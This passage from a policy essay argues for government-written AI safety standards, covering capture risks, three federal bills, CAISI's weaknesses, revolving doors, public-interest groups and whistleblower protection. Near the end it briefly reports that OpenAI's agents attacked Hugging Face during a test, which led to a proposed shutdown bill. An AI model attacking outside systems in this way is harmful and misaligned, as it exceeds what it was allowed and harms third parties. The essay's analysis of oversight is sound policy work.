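The Commission cannot write a standard itself, though, and must by law give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. In February 2011 a freeze shut down power plants across Texas. Staff from both bodies recommended better winter protection, and NERC published a voluntary guideline. The Commission did not approve a compulsory cold-weather standard until August 2021, six months after another freeze had cut power to millions of Texans and led to more than 200 deaths.

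AI officials would therefore do better with the power to amend a framework as well as reject it. It also matters what happens when officials do nothing. If a framework took effect unless they objected within 30 days, an understaffed agency would end up approving frameworks it had never read. If every framework needed an official's signature, delays would hurt the developer, which would give it a reason to write a framework that officials could check quickly, but also a reason to lobby for a shallower check.

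### Writing a minimum

With a public minimum, the government sets the lowest acceptable level of safeguards instead of the developer. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a state required at least medium safeguards for any model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. Alder could no longer save $15 million by choosing light safeguards, whatever its framework said about power grids. Birch, its stricter competitor, could still promise stronger safeguards than the state required.

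Car safety is the best-known success of government minimum standards. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. In 2015 it estimated that safety technologies such as seat belts and airbags had saved about 600,000 American lives since 1960. This is the regulator's own estimate and includes technologies that manufacturers introduced before any rule required them, so the standards account for only some of the lives saved.

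California may move in this direction. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Developers would also need independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of regulatory markets. These are only proposals, but SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs), became law. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

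A minimum standard can fail if it is too low, because developers may treat it as sufficient. It can also go out of date or override stricter rules elsewhere. The technology industry has long wanted a single federal standard to replace state laws, and a weak one would have cancelled the stronger parts of New York's and Illinois's laws.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three federal proposals from late 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The proposals differ on who would write the standards and who would test models against them.

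| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who writes the standard | The government | The government, through its conditions for approval | Developers write their own risk plans, with no binding federal safety standard |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs | IVOs |
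| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| When it takes effect | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Not before the regulator has IVOs to rely on | Not before the regulator has licensed IVOs |

Alder would do worst under SAFE, because public evaluators would test its model before the company used it internally or released it, and would judge the results against a threshold Alder had not written. Under MONITOR, Alder would have to persuade the regulator to approve the model. Under FRONTIER, an IVO would review Alder's practices, but Alder might keep its own threshold. As introduced in July, FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development only if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios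 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Supporters of FRONTIER think flexibility is its strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are held accountable for real outcomes. However, catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are lenient.

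SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs presented the bill as an answer to company-written rules. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

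The sponsors released SAFE's draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but they call the 18-month wait before most of its rules start its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those rules would start in July 2028. A lot could change before then, since OpenAI changed its cyberattack tests five times in the ten months to February 2026. But a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators, and the emergency powers would cover part of the gap.

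FRONTIER was still changing when the other two bills appeared. The July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revision that keeps state laws that offer more protection, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, had not joined the revision. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

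Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and President Trump said in September that existing powers were enough.

A power to block models also needs a check against political misuse, which developers have had more reason to fear since the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. Senators negotiating a separate bill have discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering requiring developers to show that they take reasonable care and having government auditors test their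 products. Court review would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but judges would need evidence from someone other than the developer.

### Testing without relying on the developer

Public testing narrows the gap in knowledge that lets a developer pass off a weak standard as a good one. It works best when the company cannot predict the test. Volkswagen sold about 480,000 diesel cars in the US with software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring cars on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and admitted the deception only in September 2015, after California's regulator had done more tests and officials had refused to approve the next year's diesel models. AI regulators would also need tests that developers have not seen and the power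 to refuse a release.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a required check before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. CAISI is far from ready to do that testing. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. METR, the non-profit evaluator, raised seven times CAISI's annual budget from donors in six months.

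CAISI's leadership has been unstable as well. In April the government hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has run CAISI on an interim basis since. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House left CAISI out when it launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws.

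The centre has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which suggests that developers don't always want a weak regulator.

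The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has had steadier support. It has hired researchers from the leading developers, tested models before release and published the software it uses to run evaluations, which lets outsiders check its methods. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no power to stop a release.

Ministers also control the British institute's remit. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department that runs the institute has also signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring AI into public services and attract investment. A bad test result could embarrass the ministers who negotiated those agreements. Britain has shown that money can buy public expertise, but it has not made the institute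 independent or given its findings legal force.

### Hiring from the companies being regulated

The removal of Burns shows that governments share METR's hiring problem. If a government refuses to hire people who have worked for developers, its testers will know less than the developers, but hiring them risks cultural capture. Burns lost his job while the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether officials were avoiding a conflict of interest or punishing the company.

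General conflict-of-interest rules would be fairer than decisions about individuals. US law bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances, and usually keeps them out of matters involving a recent employer for a year. Officials who leave may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled. An AI regulator could apply such rules equally to former staff of every developer. But the regulator would supervise about five companies, and an official who had to stay out of one company's cases could not compare its results with the others'. Such comparisons are one of the regulator's best ways to spot a weak test.

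The prospect of a job in industry seems to affect officials in different ways. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. DeHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively than colleagues who did not. A lawyer can impress many possible employers by winning cases, while a patent examiner can favor one particular company. Officials who oversee AI developers are probably closer to the examiners, because only a few companies could hire them to do similar work.

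Banning government testers from joining a developer soon after they leave office would give them less reason to go easy on a future employer, but it would also discourage recruits. If an engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a developer accepts $200,000 from the government, a two-year ban on returning could cost the engineer up to another $1.6 million. The government could pay former testers during the ban, which would be cheap compared with losing them or having them favor developers.

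### A seat for a public-interest group

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a safeguard they called tripartism. They thought regulators and companies often do better by cooperating than by fighting, because a company that trusts its regulator shares information and solves problems more cheaply. But cooperation and capture both become more likely when the same few people deal with each other repeatedly and have room to use their judgement. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted to add a public-interest group as a third party, with access to all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations, and the same power as the regulator to take the company to court.

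The group makes capture more expensive. In the earlier example, the developer saves $15 million if it can use light safeguards instead of medium ones. If winning officials over cost $6 million in lobbying and well-paid jobs, it would still gain $9 million. If it also had to win over a public-interest group at the same price, it would gain only $3 million. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the seat, so that one that had gone quiet could lose it. If the developer had to win over a rival group as well, the total would be $18 million, more than it would save. The groups would have no reason to object to a cheaper test that was just as good, so useful cooperation could continue.

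Research on workplace safety supports part of this reasoning. David Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) found that unionised American workplaces were more likely to get safety inspections, and that inspectors there looked more closely and imposed higher penalties. Unions had the right information, members at risk, and legal rights, such as the right to accompany an inspector. Few AI safety groups have anything comparable.

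Public-interest groups also need money that developers and politicians cannot easily withdraw. Since 1988 California has let consumer groups challenge insurers' requests to raise prices. A group that makes a substantial contribution can recover its costs from the insurer. One organisation, Consumer Watchdog, has received most of the fees, so the system has been less open to competition than Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. A similar system for AI would have to decide which public interests to represent. The Center for Democracy & Technology has warned that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

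Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead put public-interest members on the companies' boards. Under her framework for federal AI charters, each board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These members would learn of problems early, but the rest of the board could outvote them. They would also lack the most important power in tripartism, which is to sue when the regulator does not act.

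### Publishing drafts and meetings

Outsiders can object to a weak standard only if they see it in time. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises reporting that the White House gave frontier developers a draft of its voluntary federal standards in July 2026 and asked for their comments. The public still had no draft at the end of the month. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the government's framework for evaluating models and received 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these records revealed the framework only "very partly".

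Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft of a federal AI law to legislators. The public learned its contents when Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Companies are entitled to propose laws, but readers of the final text should be able to see which parts companies proposed.

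Meeting records make this kind of influence measurable. After the financial crisis, US agencies published logs of their meetings about the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) found that about 93% of the meetings before the first draft were with the financial industry and its lawyers. This does not show that the rule was too weak, but it helps later readers decide what to examine. An AI agency should therefore start its log before the first draft of a standard.

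Publishing a draft does not guarantee that officials listen to everyone equally. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 public comments. Agencies changed their final rules to suit business commenters but did not appear to do so for others. Businesses may have sent better evidence. Either way, people who can't afford to produce such evidence will get less from a comment period, which is a reason to also fund public-interest groups. An agency can publish its thresholds and meeting records while keeping its test questions secret, as Hassabis proposed.

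### Protecting employees who report problems

Employees may know that a test was weak or that a manager overruled an engineer long before an official could find out. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than the securities regulator or the auditors did. In health care, where the law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or suffered other retaliation.

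AI laws protect whistleblowers but offer them little financial reward. If California paid informants up to 30% of a penalty, as the federal financial regulator does, an informant would receive at most $300,000 from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Many AI engineers would lose much more than that by leaving a developer. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Connecticut's new law protects whistleblowers and covers how companies handle internal reports of risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the June draft that grew into FRONTIER also included whistleblower protections.

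These protections may not cover reports to the people an employee is most likely to tell. SB 53 covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but it does not mention private evaluators such as METR. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in the dispute over OpenAI's October firings, one of the three employees blamed their commitment to safety. If evaluators work inside developers, the law should protect employees who report safety concerns to them as it protects those who report to officials.

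### Setting an expiry date

An expiry date stops an early, lenient standard from becoming permanent because nobody returns to it. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, but the block would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Jayapal's charters would need approval again every ten years, a long time in a field where developers revise their tests every few months.

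Expiry dates also give the industry a regular chance to bargain. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. The law behind the fees expires every five years, so before Congress renews it, the agency negotiates its performance targets with those companies. Congress later required the agency to consult patients' groups too and to publish minutes of the negotiations.

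An AI standard's expiry date matters less than what happens if nobody agrees on a new text. If the standard lapsed with no replacement, developers could get weaker rules by stalling. If a strict public minimum took over instead, they would have a reason to help write a better standard on time.

### When a public agency is captured

Industries capture public agencies too, as defenders of company-written standards can fairly point out. The US Minerals Management Service supervised offshore oil drilling and collected the government's oil revenues. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's revenue offices had accepted gifts and hospitality from oil and gas companies. Two years later the inspector general reported that an agency inspector had examined one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

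The agency also had the legal power to write safety rules but often adopted the industry's. In 1991 it began considering compulsory safety-management programmes, but it left them voluntary and relied on a text from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and main lobbyist. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. Its crew had misread a pressure test, and no federal rule set out a procedure for that test. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded that the institute's lobbying role had compromised its standards, and that the agency's reliance on them had weakened the whole federal regulatory system. The government made the safety programmes compulsory that October and broke up the agency.

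Some of this was plainly misconduct, but scholars disagree about how far capture explains the agency's failures. Christopher Carrigan (2014) argues in *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, that the agency was largely carrying out politicians' wish to expand drilling and revenue. On either account, legal authority was not enough. An agency without its own engineers will copy the industry's standards, and one that must also promote the industry has a reason not to question them. CAISI lacks the staff, and the British institute's parent department must also promote the industry.

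Governments can also make mistakes when they write the rules themselves. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

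Having the government write the standard still lowers the risk. A developer that writes its own can save the $15 million in the example without persuading anyone. If officials write it, the developer must first persuade them, and they do not profit from light safeguards. The developer may fail, and it may also be caught if officials have to publish their drafts and records of their meetings. Legislators can then correct the standard without the developer's consent, as they could with a gap like the one in the Kill Switch Act.
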